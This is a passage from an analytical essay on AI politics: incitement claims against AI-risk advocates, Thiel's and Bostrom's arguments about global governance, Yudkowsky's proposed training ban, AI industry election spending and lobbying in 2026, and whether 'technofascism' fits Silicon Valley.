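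Two later cases show how strict the test is. In 1973 the court protected an anti-war demonstrator who had shouted that the crowd would take the street later, on the grounds that he was not calling for imminent action. In 1982 it held that the First Amendment protected a speech by Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who had told Black residents of a Mississippi county that those who broke a boycott of white-owned shops would get their necks broken. Some violence occurred, but weeks or months after the speech.

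A book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone comes nowhere near meeting this test. Neither does "It's time to actually act", because it mentions no crime and people say the same thing before a march. Even a document that urges readers to kill executives might not meet the test if nobody was likely to act on it immediately. A prosecutor could still try other laws, such as those against threats or soliciting murder. The known charges against Moreno-Gama concern what he did and don't include incitement.

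So if Krishnan meant "incite" in the legal sense, he was wrong. He more likely meant it loosely. The legal test doesn't settle whether that looser accusation is fair, because the test limits what the government may punish, and legal speech can still be reckless.

### Whether the charge would silence true warnings

Suppose AI really does have a one in five chance of killing everyone. Announcing this would frighten people, and a few of them might turn violent. If the risk of violence were reason enough to keep quiet, the public would never hear about the danger. Worse dangers are more frightening when described honestly, so this rule would suppress true warnings most reliably when people most needed them.

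Opponents of slavery faced a similar charge. After John Brown raided the federal armoury at Harpers Ferry in 1859, hoping to start a slave revolt, Southern politicians blamed the Republican Party's attacks on slavery. Abraham Lincoln replied that "John Brown was no Republican" and that nobody had implicated a single Republican in the raid. Denunciations of slavery probably did influence Brown, but they were true, and silence would have done far more harm than the raid did.

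Accepting the charge would also mean silencing many of the people who make it, because if people are to blame for influence they did not intend, hardly anyone who argues about AI in strong terms is innocent. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he later signed the extinction statement. A disturbed reader of Andreessen's line about "a form of murder" could conclude that safety researchers are murderers. People who object to calling opponents fascists face the same difficulty.

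The remaining part of the charge is an argument for accuracy. True and exaggerated warnings carry the same small risk that a listener turns violent, but an exaggerated warning has less benefit, or none, to weigh against it. Whether doomers are to blame for frightening people therefore depends heavily on whether they are right about the danger, which the attack on Altman's home does not settle. The attack does give them a reason to be careful about dates. A listener who hears that extinction is certain and months away has less reason to try peaceful political action, such as a petition, than one who hears that the chance is 10% and that a bill is before Congress.

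### Thiel and the Antichrist

*Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* (Dragu, September 2026) asked whether the warnings were "an excuse for global control". The article appeared in The New American, a magazine of the John Birch Society, which has feared world government since the Cold War. The best-known advocate of the idea is Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor who co-founded PayPal and Palantir. He gave four private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in September and October 2025, and newspapers soon obtained recordings.

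In Christian tradition, the Antichrist is a deceiver who gains power over the world shortly before it ends. Thiel said people in the 17th or 18th century would have imagined this figure as an evil scientist, but in the 21st century it would be "a luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg or Eliezer Yudkowsky. Thiel had once been an important donor to Yudkowsky's research institute.

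The theology is impossible to test, but Thiel also has a secular argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI could each destroy civilisation.
2. People who are frightened enough will accept any authority that promises them safety.
3. Only a world government could control these technologies everywhere.
4. A world government would have no rivals, and its subjects would have nowhere to flee, so a tyranny of this kind could last indefinitely.
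5. So people who keep talking about existential risk are preparing the way for a permanent tyranny.

Thiel accepts the first premise, unlike those who call the danger a hoax. He thinks that both catastrophe and tyranny are possible and that most people worry about only one of them. The fourth premise is also strong. Refugees from Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union had other countries to go to, and those countries helped bring down both regimes.

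The third is the weak one. In an interview with The New York Times in June 2025, Thiel described the usual remedy for AI as a world government that controls all the computers and logs every keystroke. Most safety advocates ask for nothing like that. SB 53 is mostly a disclosure law, and even the pause letter asked existing governments to impose its moratorium.

Thiel's interviewer, Ross Douthat, suggested that Thiel might be helping to build the tyranny he fears, because a tyrant who wanted to watch everybody would find Palantir's data-analysis software useful. Thiel said that this was obviously not what he thought he was doing. Douthat's objection doesn't refute Thiel's argument, but it shows that tyranny could come through a technology company as well as through its regulators, which is the fear behind the word "technofascism".

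### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) gives Thiel's third premise its best support. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could make a nuclear bomb in a kitchen from ordinary materials. Among billions of people, some would want to destroy a city, and no police force today could stop them all.

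Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless humanity leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments have a limited ability to prevent crimes, the world has no reliable way to solve global problems together, and people have a wide variety of motives. He considers four remedies: restricting technology, changing people's motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. To show how far policing might have to go, he describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones, and officers check the feed when software flags something suspicious.

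Critics sometimes quote this as a plan, but Bostrom says only that it would be unreasonable to feel sure the hypothesis is false. He says that the need to survive a black ball would be one reason for stronger surveillance and global governance, and he warns that both could lead to lasting oppression. The name "freedom tag" is plainly ironic. The panopticon is a response to weapons that an individual could make at home, and the paper is not mainly about AI escaping human control.

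Whether AI belongs in that category depends on how much equipment a dangerous system needs. Training a leading model today takes a huge data centre full of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. A government can find such a building from its electricity use without reading anyone's messages. Governments can therefore control AI with far less than a panopticon as long as powerful AI is hard to build.

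That may not last. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halved about every eight months. Suppose training a dangerous system today takes 10^26 operations, which is the threshold in SB 53, and the trend continues for ten years. After 15 halvings, training the same system would take about 3 × 10^21 operations. One leading chip of 2024, doing a realistic 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could finish in about three months. Trends like this often slow down, and a defender would also have much better AI by then. But if the trend did continue, a government that wanted to stop every dangerous training run would eventually have to track individual chips, so Thiel's worry is reasonable on this point.

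### What Yudkowsky proposes

Yudkowsky published his best-known proposal in Time magazine in March 2023, a week after the pause letter, which he thought asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. Countries would shut down the large chip clusters used for training, track all sales of those chips, and cap the computing power allowed for training, lowering the cap as training became more efficient.

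The article became notorious for its passage on enforcement. If a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, he wrote, others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that was necessary to prevent large training runs. He did not propose a world government or, as some critics have claimed, nuclear strikes on data centres. But the airstrikes could hit a country that had never agreed to the ban, so calling his proposal simply a treaty leaves out the most important part.

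In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares put the limit very low. They suggest banning anyone from keeping more than eight of the most advanced chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and they would also ban publishing research on more powerful AI methods. Both follow from the arithmetic above, because a limit on computing is useless if new methods keep reducing the amount of computing that powerful AI needs. Monitoring chips would affect very few households. The research ban is a more serious loss of freedom, since it would make some scientific papers illegal everywhere, and a government could stretch the category to cover work it disliked.

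### Treaties and product rules

Safety advocates usually reply that countries already control dangerous things without a world government. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has about 190 members and provides for inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. Almost every country has joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Within countries, regulators approve medicines and certify aircraft, and few people see drug approval as a step towards tyranny. Most AI bills resemble these product rules, and SB 53 is much closer to them than to Bostrom's panopticon.

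The comparison weakens as the claimed danger grows. Product regulation usually improves after people have died. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. The next year Congress required companies to show that new drugs were safe. People who expect a failed superintelligence to kill everyone can't rely on learning from the first failure. A national regulator also has no power over a model trained abroad.

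Arms control does extend across borders, but some countries stay out, withdraw or cheat. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons and then ran an enormous secret programme to make them. Humanity has survived these failures because one more country with a bomb doesn't mean the end of the world. If even one superintelligence would end the world, as Yudkowsky believes, a treaty with the nuclear treaty's record would only delay the disaster. That delay might still be very valuable, especially if researchers used it to make AI safe.

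AI would also be harder to give up than nerve gas, which only armies and terrorist groups want. A country that stopped training advanced models would lose medicines, profits and military strength, so the temptation to cheat would be much greater. Inspectors would have some advantages, since chip factories are few and large data centres are hard to hide. But a finished model is a file that a thief can copy, unlike a stock of enriched uranium.

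States have also used force against suspected weapons programmes, with mixed results. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. In 2003 the United States led an invasion of Iraq to remove weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist. Under Yudkowsky's treaty, intelligence agencies would have to distinguish data centres running forbidden training from ordinary ones, and a mistake could start a war between nuclear powers.

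The tyranny charge is therefore weak against most of what safety advocates request, but much stronger against those who are most certain of doom. Someone who puts the risk at 5% can accept disclosure laws, inspections and a treaty that some countries break, but someone who thinks the first superintelligence anywhere will kill everyone needs enforcement that almost never fails, for as long as people know how to build one. Yudkowsky openly accepts this, but no government has yet enforced a ban that well without the sort of power that Thiel fears.

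## Warnings about technology companies' political power

Peter Thiel fears a government strong enough to control technology everywhere, while many of his critics fear that a few technology companies and their owners are becoming strong enough to control the government. President Joe Biden gave the best-known version of this warning in his farewell address on 15 January 2025. He said that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America" and worried about "the potential rise of a tech-industrial complex". He adapted the second phrase from "military-industrial complex", which Eisenhower used in a 1961 speech where he also warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite".

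Five days after Biden spoke, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai sat in front of Donald Trump's cabinet nominees at his inauguration. The seating is poor evidence of a "tech oligarchy", though people who use the term often cite it. Rich men might sit near a president because they control him or because they need favours from him. It also takes much more evidence to show that technology owners rule than to show that they have outsized influence.

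Critics say technology companies gain political influence mainly by spending money on elections and lobbying, exchanging staff with government, running systems the state depends on, and controlling what the public sees.

### Election spending and lobbying

Since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision in 2010, American companies have been able to spend unlimited sums for or against candidates, as long as they don't coordinate with a campaign. Helping a candidate win may earn that politician's gratitude, but influencing politicians through fear costs less, because ending one career can make hundreds of others cautious. The cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, took credit when Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost in 2024. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) says that much of the leverage such groups have in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them.

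Leading the Future, the largest AI industry network, copied Fairshake's design and shares a strategist with it, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. It wants light regulation and a single federal law that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz have given it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, have together given another $25 million. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), its official filing for the first quarter, shows that it received half of the Andreessen Horowitz money and gave $10 million to other political committees. Those committees are its affiliates, one for each party, and they buy most of the advertisements.

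The opposing network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and also has an arm for each party. Much of its known funding comes from Anthropic and its staff. The table gives each committee's spending on federal candidates. Citation Needed and Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* compiled the figures from Federal Election Commission filings.

| Committee | Network and party focus | Spent | Largest item | Result | Compiled by |
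|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think Big | Leading the Future, Democrats | $18.8m | $8.2m against Alex Bores | Bores lost | Transformer |
| American Mission | Leading the Future, Republicans | $16.3m | About $2.7m for Darline Graham | Graham lost | Citation Needed |
| Building the Future | Leading the Future, pro-data centre | $2.5m | All of it for Graham | Graham lost | Transformer |
| Jobs and Democracy | Public First, Democrats | $18.5m | $15.0m for Bores | Bores lost | Transformer |
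| Defending Our Values | Public First, Republicans | $7.9m | $1.5m for Carlos De La Cruz | De La Cruz lost | Transformer |

That makes about $37.6 million for Leading the Future and $26.4 million for Public First. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, also counted Public First's allies and found that all the groups favouring regulation had spent $44.4 million by 6 November, against $27.9 million from the industry side. Her industry total is lower than the one above, probably because her source did not yet include some filings. Whichever industry total is used, the industry does not seem to have outspent its opponents, although a good part of the opponents' money also came from an AI company.

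The most expensive contest was the June primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's RAISE Act. According to Fortune (2026), groups favouring regulation spent $19 million to help him and Leading the Future spent $8 million to stop him. He came second to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety and promised on election night not to take his cues from either company. Leading the Future therefore did not gain an ally from the defeat it wanted. Other legislators may still remember that a co-author of an AI law lost after an $8 million campaign against him, even though his supporters spent more than twice as much.

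In November, Leading the Future backed Republicans in three competitive races, for a Senate seat in South Carolina and House seats in Montana and North Carolina. All three lost. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Graham, the South Carolina candidate, lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Nearly all the network's wins came in safe seats.

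Groups favouring regulation had better results, but so did Democrats generally, and a candidate's party predicts these results better than the source of the AI money does. Public First's Democrats won their November races and most of its Republicans lost. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together campaigned against candidates friendly to the industry, and all 11 of their targets lost (ten people, since both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio). Most of the targets were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took more than 40 House seats from Republicans, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democrats' wider gains. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First.

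Win rates can mislead because they include safe seats. White found that Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favourites, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Spending on safe seats still makes sense as a way to gain access, since the winners will be in Congress when it votes on AI. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated in late October that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. He takes this as a sign that the groups knew how unpopular AI had become.

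AI super PACs also adapt their messages to the audience. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) describes one advertisement that praises a Utah Democrat because he "fought back against MAGA" and another that calls a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Andrew Ng's complaint about campaigners who say whatever will move people applies to these PACs at least as well as to safety groups.

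Spending on candidates is the best-documented part of the subject because the law requires committees to report it. But each network has an affiliated nonprofit that can keep its donors secret. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) describes the pro-regulation network's nonprofit, whose backers are mostly unknown apart from Anthropic. In a complaint to the election commission, Campaign Legal Center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) makes the unproven allegation that Think Big and American Mission paid suppliers through shell companies to hide how they spend their money.

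Between elections, lobbyists can offer busy officials technical explanations, draft wording and arguments they can reuse. Meta alone spent more than $24 million on federal lobbying in 2024. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, observed that much of Trump's July 2025 AI plan repeated the talking points of industry lobbyists. The resemblance is easy to check, but it doesn't establish whether the lobbyists persuaded the White House or whether it already agreed with them.

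### People who move between companies and government

An official who comes from the technology industry understands the technology, but may also own stock in the industry's companies, share its assumptions and expect to work in it again. These ties can influence the official's decisions without any bribery. Someone who spent ten years among investors will naturally find an investor's objection to a rule easier to understand than a tenant's or a teacher's.

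The clearest example is David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI while remaining a partner in his venture capital firm, under ethics waivers. The New York Times reported in late 2025 that he still held hundreds of investments with ties to AI. Sacks denied having a conflict of interest. Executives at his firm are among the directors of the pro-industry group Innovation Council Action, according to *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026). Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record that the group had spent anything directly on federal elections, though such a group can promote its views without buying election advertisements.

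Anthropic also recruits from government. It hired Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy on Biden's National Security Council, to lead its national security policy.

These moves are public, but outsiders usually have to guess what difference they made. In May 2026, Trump backed away from a 90-day review of new models after Sacks and industry leaders objected. That is an unusually direct case, though he might have backed down without their objections. A government that refused to hire anyone from AI companies would have few people able to question what the companies told it.

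### Dependence on company systems

In August 2025 the US Army signed an agreement with Palantir worth up to $10 billion over ten years, replacing 75 contracts. Buying in bulk can save money, but leaving a supplier becomes expensive as an agency moves its data into that company's software and trains its staff on it. If switching would cost $500 million, the supplier can overcharge by almost that much before the agency gains by leaving. The supplier may also know better than the agency what the system can do, which makes its advice hard to refuse.

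Suppliers rarely make open threats, so most claims about this kind of leverage are inferred from the size of contracts and the shortage of alternatives. Musk did make an open threat in June 2025, when he announced during a quarrel with Trump that SpaceX would begin retiring its Dragon spacecraft, then the only American vehicle regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. He withdrew the threat within hours. The episode showed that the government depended on him, and perhaps that he also depended on the government, which was one of his largest customers.

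Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over whether the company could restrict the military's use of its AI. Anthropic had won a contract worth up to $200 million in 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems, and OpenAI soon reached its own agreement with the Pentagon.

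In August 2026 a federal court in California found that designating Anthropic a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's parallel designation under a different law, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

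Critics of technology companies make a similar argument, since they also worry about a supplier that can alter a system the state relies on. The Pentagon could act on this worry because it had other possible suppliers. An agency with only one would have been in a much weaker position.

### Control of what people see

The owner of a social network decides how it ranks posts, and the developer of a chatbot shapes its answers. Either can favour a cause without users noticing. In February 2023 the newsletter Platformer reported that Twitter engineers had changed the ranking system to boost Musk's posts after one of Biden's drew more attention. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions and corrected it.

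Owners and their staff clearly have this power, and some have used it, but how far it changes anyone's politics is less certain. In an experiment around the 2020 election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in date order for three months. This changed what they saw but had no detectable effect on how polarised they were. Germain Gauthier and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2026 that turning on X's ranked feed moved users' opinions somewhat towards conservative positions. Neither experiment tested what happens when a whole country uses the same feed for years, so claims that platform owners swing elections still rest mostly on inference.

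### Whether these warnings are alarmist too

The events of 2026 give sceptics considerable evidence against the claim that technology companies rule the country. The AI industry's side lost the Senate race in South Carolina, its biggest bet on a competitive seat in November. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. On election day, voters opposed data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

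The companies also do not act as one. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in political donations from AI companies, executives and investors, and describes an industry buying the policies it wants. But that total includes money from both Anthropic and its opponents. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), White says the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The two factions have spent $27 million opposing each other over a single seat, so neither can be said to control Congress.

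A company worth close to $1 trillion could not get the Pentagon to accept two limits on the use of its product. This is very strong evidence against the idea that technology companies simply rule. It is less reassuring to anyone who fears an alliance between the state and compliant companies (roughly what some critics mean by "technofascism"), because the company that wanted limits lost the business to a competitor.

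The poor election results are also weaker evidence than they seem. All three of the Leading the Future-backed candidates who lost competitive races were Republicans in a Democratic landslide, and the stakes are large enough that one bad year need not discourage further spending. A law that reduced the value of a $1 trillion company by 1% would cost its owners $10 billion. Spending $37.6 million to prevent it would pay off if that lowered the law's chance of passing by about 0.4 percentage points. Leading the Future has more than $20 million left and says it is looking to 2028. This calculation assumes that the money helps, though, and by November an industry donation may have been a liability in some races.

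More important, the industry got much of what it wanted from Washington without winning an election. In December 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state AI laws, Trump pursued a similar aim without a vote in Congress by signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Technology companies also gave money to the president's side as well as to candidates. Public Citizen's *Corporate Supremacist Super PACs Drive $500 Million Midterm Spending Surge* counts $6 million from large technology and AI companies to MAGA Inc., the main pro-Trump super PAC, and AI companies had also donated to his inauguration.

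None of this proves that the money bought the policy. Trump has his own reasons for opposing regulation, including competition with China, and he might have signed the same order without the money. But the critics don't need to prove that it bought the policy to show unequal influence. In polls, most Americans said they wanted AI rules even if they slowed development, but federal policy through most of 2025 and 2026 was much closer to what Andreessen wanted.

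I think "oligarchy" is alarmist if it means the companies already rule, and fair if it means their owners have far more say than other citizens. The new Congress will provide some better evidence. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members to fear the industry's super PACs less and to pass a strong AI law in early 2027. If they do this over the companies' objections, the claim that technology owners rule will be hard to defend. If they fail, critics will have to find out whether lobbying or the president stopped the bill.

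## What technofascism means and whether the word fits

Someone who calls technology owners oligarchs is saying that a few rich people have too much power. "Technofascist" is a more serious accusation, but people use the word to mean different things. Some mean rule by technical experts, some mean a merger of technology companies with the state, and others mean fascist ideas that technology helps to spread and put into practice. A government could easily fit one of these descriptions and not the others.

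### From Manchuria to Silicon Valley

The historian Janis Mimura, in *Planning for Empire* (2011), applied the term "techno-fascism" to Japan's "reform bureaucrats", young and highly educated officials who gained influence in the 1930s. They thought the Great Depression had shown that free markets were obsolete, and also rejected Soviet communism. Fascism appealed to them as a modern third way, in which experts would plan the economy for the nation and for war. They tried out their ideas in Manchukuo, the puppet state Japan set up after seizing Manchuria in 1931.

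The Japanese bureaucrats set out to take decisions away from politicians and shareholders. They created planning agencies that ranked above the ordinary ministries and answered to almost nobody. They also wanted to separate company ownership from management, so that shareholders would keep their property while the state directed production. The army and right-wing politicians supplied the force, and the emperor's divine status gave the plan legitimacy. The alliance weakened as Japan began to lose the war. Nobusuke Kishi, the best known of the bureaucrats, left the government in 1944 and became prime minister in 1957.

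Mimura's technofascists were officials who wanted to control companies, whereas critics of Silicon Valley usually fear that company owners will control officials.

In the 1990s those critics mostly worried about contempt for government. Paulina Borsook, who wrote for *Wired*, called the valley's politics "techno-libertarian". In her 2001 Yale talk *Cyberselfish*, she told law students they had come of age when people saw government, at best, as "a semi-dangerous, semi-dunderheaded animal". Richard Barbrook, who co-wrote the 1995 essay "The Californian Ideology", thought a computer-savvy "virtual class" was setting itself up as a new aristocracy, according to Tech Policy Press' *Thirty Years On, the Californian Ideology Is Alive and Well*. The Transnational Institute's *The Rise of the Techno-Tyrants* recounts that some observers also noticed a hard core of reactionaries who combined unrestrained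 capitalism with raw masculinity and the traditional family.

The journalist Gil Durán, a former Democratic political adviser, attached the label "tech fascism" to this culture decades later, in an interview called *Paulina Borsook Saw Tech Fascism Coming*. Borsook's warnings hold up well, but a programmer who wants the government to leave him alone is far from being a fascist. Peter Thiel wrote in a 2009 essay that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, but even he proposed escaping from politics into cyberspace, outer space or floating cities, and did not yet propose taking over the state.

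### The revival of 2025

The word spread quickly after Donald Trump's second inauguration. The New Yorker published "Techno-Fascism Comes to America" on 28 February 2025, when Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was sending young engineers into federal agencies to cut staff and take control of computer systems. The parallel with Japan's planners was closer than usual, because DOGE also put technical people above the ordinary departments with little public accountability.

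A month later, *Technofascism and the AI Stage of Late Capitalism* (2025), a post by the political theorist Benoit Dillet on the Blog of the APA, described DOGE as "a merger between Big Tech and the US federal state". But Musk left the government at the end of May and was quarrelling with Trump within days, and by November the head of the federal personnel office said that DOGE no longer existed as a central body. DOGE's cuts had lasting effects, but a partnership that depended on Musk and Trump staying friends was much weaker than the system Mimura studied.

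Dillet also calls the belief that regulation holds back innovation "core to technofascism". This makes the word far too broad, because many free-market economists and ordinary conservatives believe the same thing. If dislike of regulation were a sign of fascism, Margaret Thatcher would count as more fascist than Kishi. The belief also fits poorly with the record of Mussolini and Hitler, who both directed private industry heavily.

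In *Les racines idéologiques du technofascisme* ("The ideological roots of technofascism"), Durand Folco (2026) treats technofascism as essentially a set of ideas. He finds two ideologies in Trump's coalition. The populists want to restore national traditions and protect the economy from foreign trade. The Silicon Valley wing takes its ideas from Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who thinks democracy has failed and wants the state run by something like a CEO with a king's powers. Yarvin imagines a patchwork of small states that compete for residents and treat them more as customers than as citizens. He also wants a "butterfly revolution" in the United States, in which the executive takes total power.

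Durand Folco thinks DOGE began to carry out this plan, and he notes that Vice-President J. D. Vance said in 2024 that Yarvin had influenced him. This is evidence of Yarvin's influence on an important politician, but it doesn't show that his blog caused DOGE, because conservatives had wanted to shrink the federal civil service for decades before anybody read Yarvin. Durand Folco acknowledges that his essay is interpretive and critical, and not based on fieldwork.

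### The books and papers of 2026

In January the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh (2026) argued in *Technofascism* that digital technologies, their governance and the politics around them "mirror features of fascism". He sees the resemblance in mechanisms of control and forms of organisation as well as in ideas, so a technology can look fascist even if nobody who built it holds fascist views. But he also draws on theories of authoritarianism and totalitarianism, so some resemblances, such as the close surveillance of citizens also found in the Soviet Union, will not be specific to fascism.

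Durán's bestseller *The Nerd Reich* is about particular people. *Gil Durán Maps the Rise of the 'Nerd Reich'* (Hendrix, 2026) transcribes a September event in New York at which Durán described "a cult of apocalyptic billionaires" who think they are destined to end democracy and countries such as the United States, with cryptocurrency and AI as their weapons. He traces this to Thiel, Yarvin and *The Sovereign Individual*, a 1997 book that predicted the internet would make nations obsolete and free the elite from loyalty to any country. Tanguay's favourable review, also titled *The Nerd Reich*, quotes Durán's phrase for what they are building, a "post-American authoritarian dystopia".

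Naomi Klein and Astra Taylor published *End Times Fascism and the Fight for the Living World* on 15 September. Durán's *The NYT Catches Up to The Nerd Reich* (2026) reports an interview in which Taylor says that far-right ideology "has a long history in Silicon Valley" and cites Thiel's 2009 essay. The book's most original idea concerns the future that fascists promise. The novelist Umberto Eco, who grew up under Mussolini, observed that fascists expect a final battle and promise their followers a golden age afterwards. Organizing My Thoughts' *Traitors to the Earth* argues that today's fascists no longer promise a golden age, but offer nostalgia and prepare for collapse.

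Alberto Toscano, a critical theorist who has written a book on fascism, treats technofascism as a matter of both ideas and equipment. In *Capitalising on Catastrophe*, Toscano (2026) quotes a fellow critic, Jathan Sadowski, who says Palantir's purpose has always been "to provide the data infrastructure for fascism". Governments use that infrastructure to track, detain and kill people, and in Toscano's view it matters at least as much as what billionaires post online. He concedes that liberal as well as conservative governments built many of these tools. His list of the attitudes critics associate with technofascism runs from Musk's promotion of European far-right parties to Dario Amodei's hopes for lasting American dominance. Applying the word to both men makes it much less precise, because Amodei lost a Pentagon contract for refusing to allow mass surveillance of Americans.

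### Testing the word against a definition

Scholars have no single agreed definition of fascism. Roger Griffin's, one of the most influential, makes it a form of extreme nationalism built around the nation's rebirth. The historian Robert Paxton gave a fuller definition in 2004, which Fuchs, in *Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism*, quotes along with several others. It works well as a checklist:

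1. An obsession with the community's decline, humiliation or victimhood.
2. Cults of unity, energy and purity that make up for it.
3. A mass-based party of committed nationalist militants.
4. An uneasy but effective collaboration between that party and traditional elites.
5. The abandonment of democratic liberties.
6. Violence that its supporters see as redemptive, with no ethical or legal limits.
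7. The goals of internal cleansing and external expansion.

The table compares this list with four accounts of technofascism. A dash means that the feature has no clear place in the account, judging by the essays and interviews above.

| Paxton's feature | Dillet | Durán | Klein and Taylor | Toscano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decline or victimhood | – | – | Yes, as nostalgia and expected collapse | Yes, as a "reckoning" for the West |
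| Unity, energy and purity | Partly, as rule by the strong | – | Partly, without the promised paradise | Yes, as racial supremacy and eugenics |
| Mass party of militants | – | – | Only through Trump's movement | – |
| Collaboration with elites | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| End of democratic liberties | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unlimited violence | Partly, counting cuts to aid | Partly, as machinery for a future state | Partly, as acceptance of mass death | Yes |
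| Cleansing and expansion | – | Partly, as private territory | – | Yes, against migrants and abroad |

The phrase about mass death comes from *'End Times Fascism'*, a piece in Durán's newsletter, The Nerd Reich. The piece accuses "the forces we are up against" of having made peace with mass death. That is a terrible accusation, but being willing to let people die is different from glorifying violence, which is what Paxton had in mind.

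All four accounts include an attack on democracy and an alliance with elites, but those features are not enough to identify fascism. Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile abolished elections, had the support of business and let economists trained in Chicago run the economy, yet many historians classify it as a military dictatorship rather than as fascist. Someone who finds only these features in Silicon Valley has good grounds for using the word "authoritarian" but needs more evidence to use "fascist".

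The biggest problem with the word is the lack of a mass party. Billionaires have money and platforms but no militants who march for them. Mimura's bureaucrats in imperial Japan, the original case of technofascism, had no following of their own either. Paxton, one of the leading experts on fascism, thought imperial Japan was better described as an expansionist military dictatorship than as a fascist regime.

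Durand Folco answers that Trump's movement supplies the followers. Paxton had long resisted calling Trump a fascist but changed his mind after the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. If he is right, technology owners resemble the German industrialists who worked with Hitler more than they resemble Hitler. They would be the "traditional elites" of the fourth feature, and "technofascism" would be a fair name for the alliance, though not for every company in it.

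That version of the charge depends on whether Trump's government is fascist, which people were arguing about long before they argued about AI. The government has certainly pushed at the limits of the law. But in November 2026 it held elections and lost both houses of Congress heavily, and its opponents are preparing to take them over in January. This is strong evidence against Dillet's statement, in March 2025, that fascism was already "in power in the United States", at least if fascism means a regime like Mussolini's at its height. Trump could still have fascist aims, because a fascist movement can exist for years before it manages to end elections.

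If, as Klein and Taylor argue, today's far right offers its followers no better future, it lacks the national rebirth that Griffin puts at the centre of fascism. They could reply that fascism has changed, or that "Make America Great Again" promises rebirth, but the second reply would undercut their argument.

Fuchs objects to all these standard definitions because they leave out the economy. He thinks capitalist crises feed fascism, and that explaining it requires asking which businesses fund it. He proposes four features of right-wing authoritarianism: top-down leadership, nationalism, a strict division into friends and enemies, and a militant patriarchy that glorifies the soldier. He argues that authoritarians become fascist when they organise terror and try to build a society on persecuting and exterminating their enemies. That further requirement makes his standard for fascism, if anything,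 higher than Paxton's, although his four features are easier to satisfy than Paxton's list.

### Palantir's 22 points

On 19 April 2026 Palantir posted a 22-point summary of *The Technological Republic*, a book by its chief executive, Alex Karp, and its head of corporate affairs, Nicholas Zamiska. Within days the post had 32 million views, according to *Palantir published a mini manifesto calling some cultures ‘harmful’ and ‘middling’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

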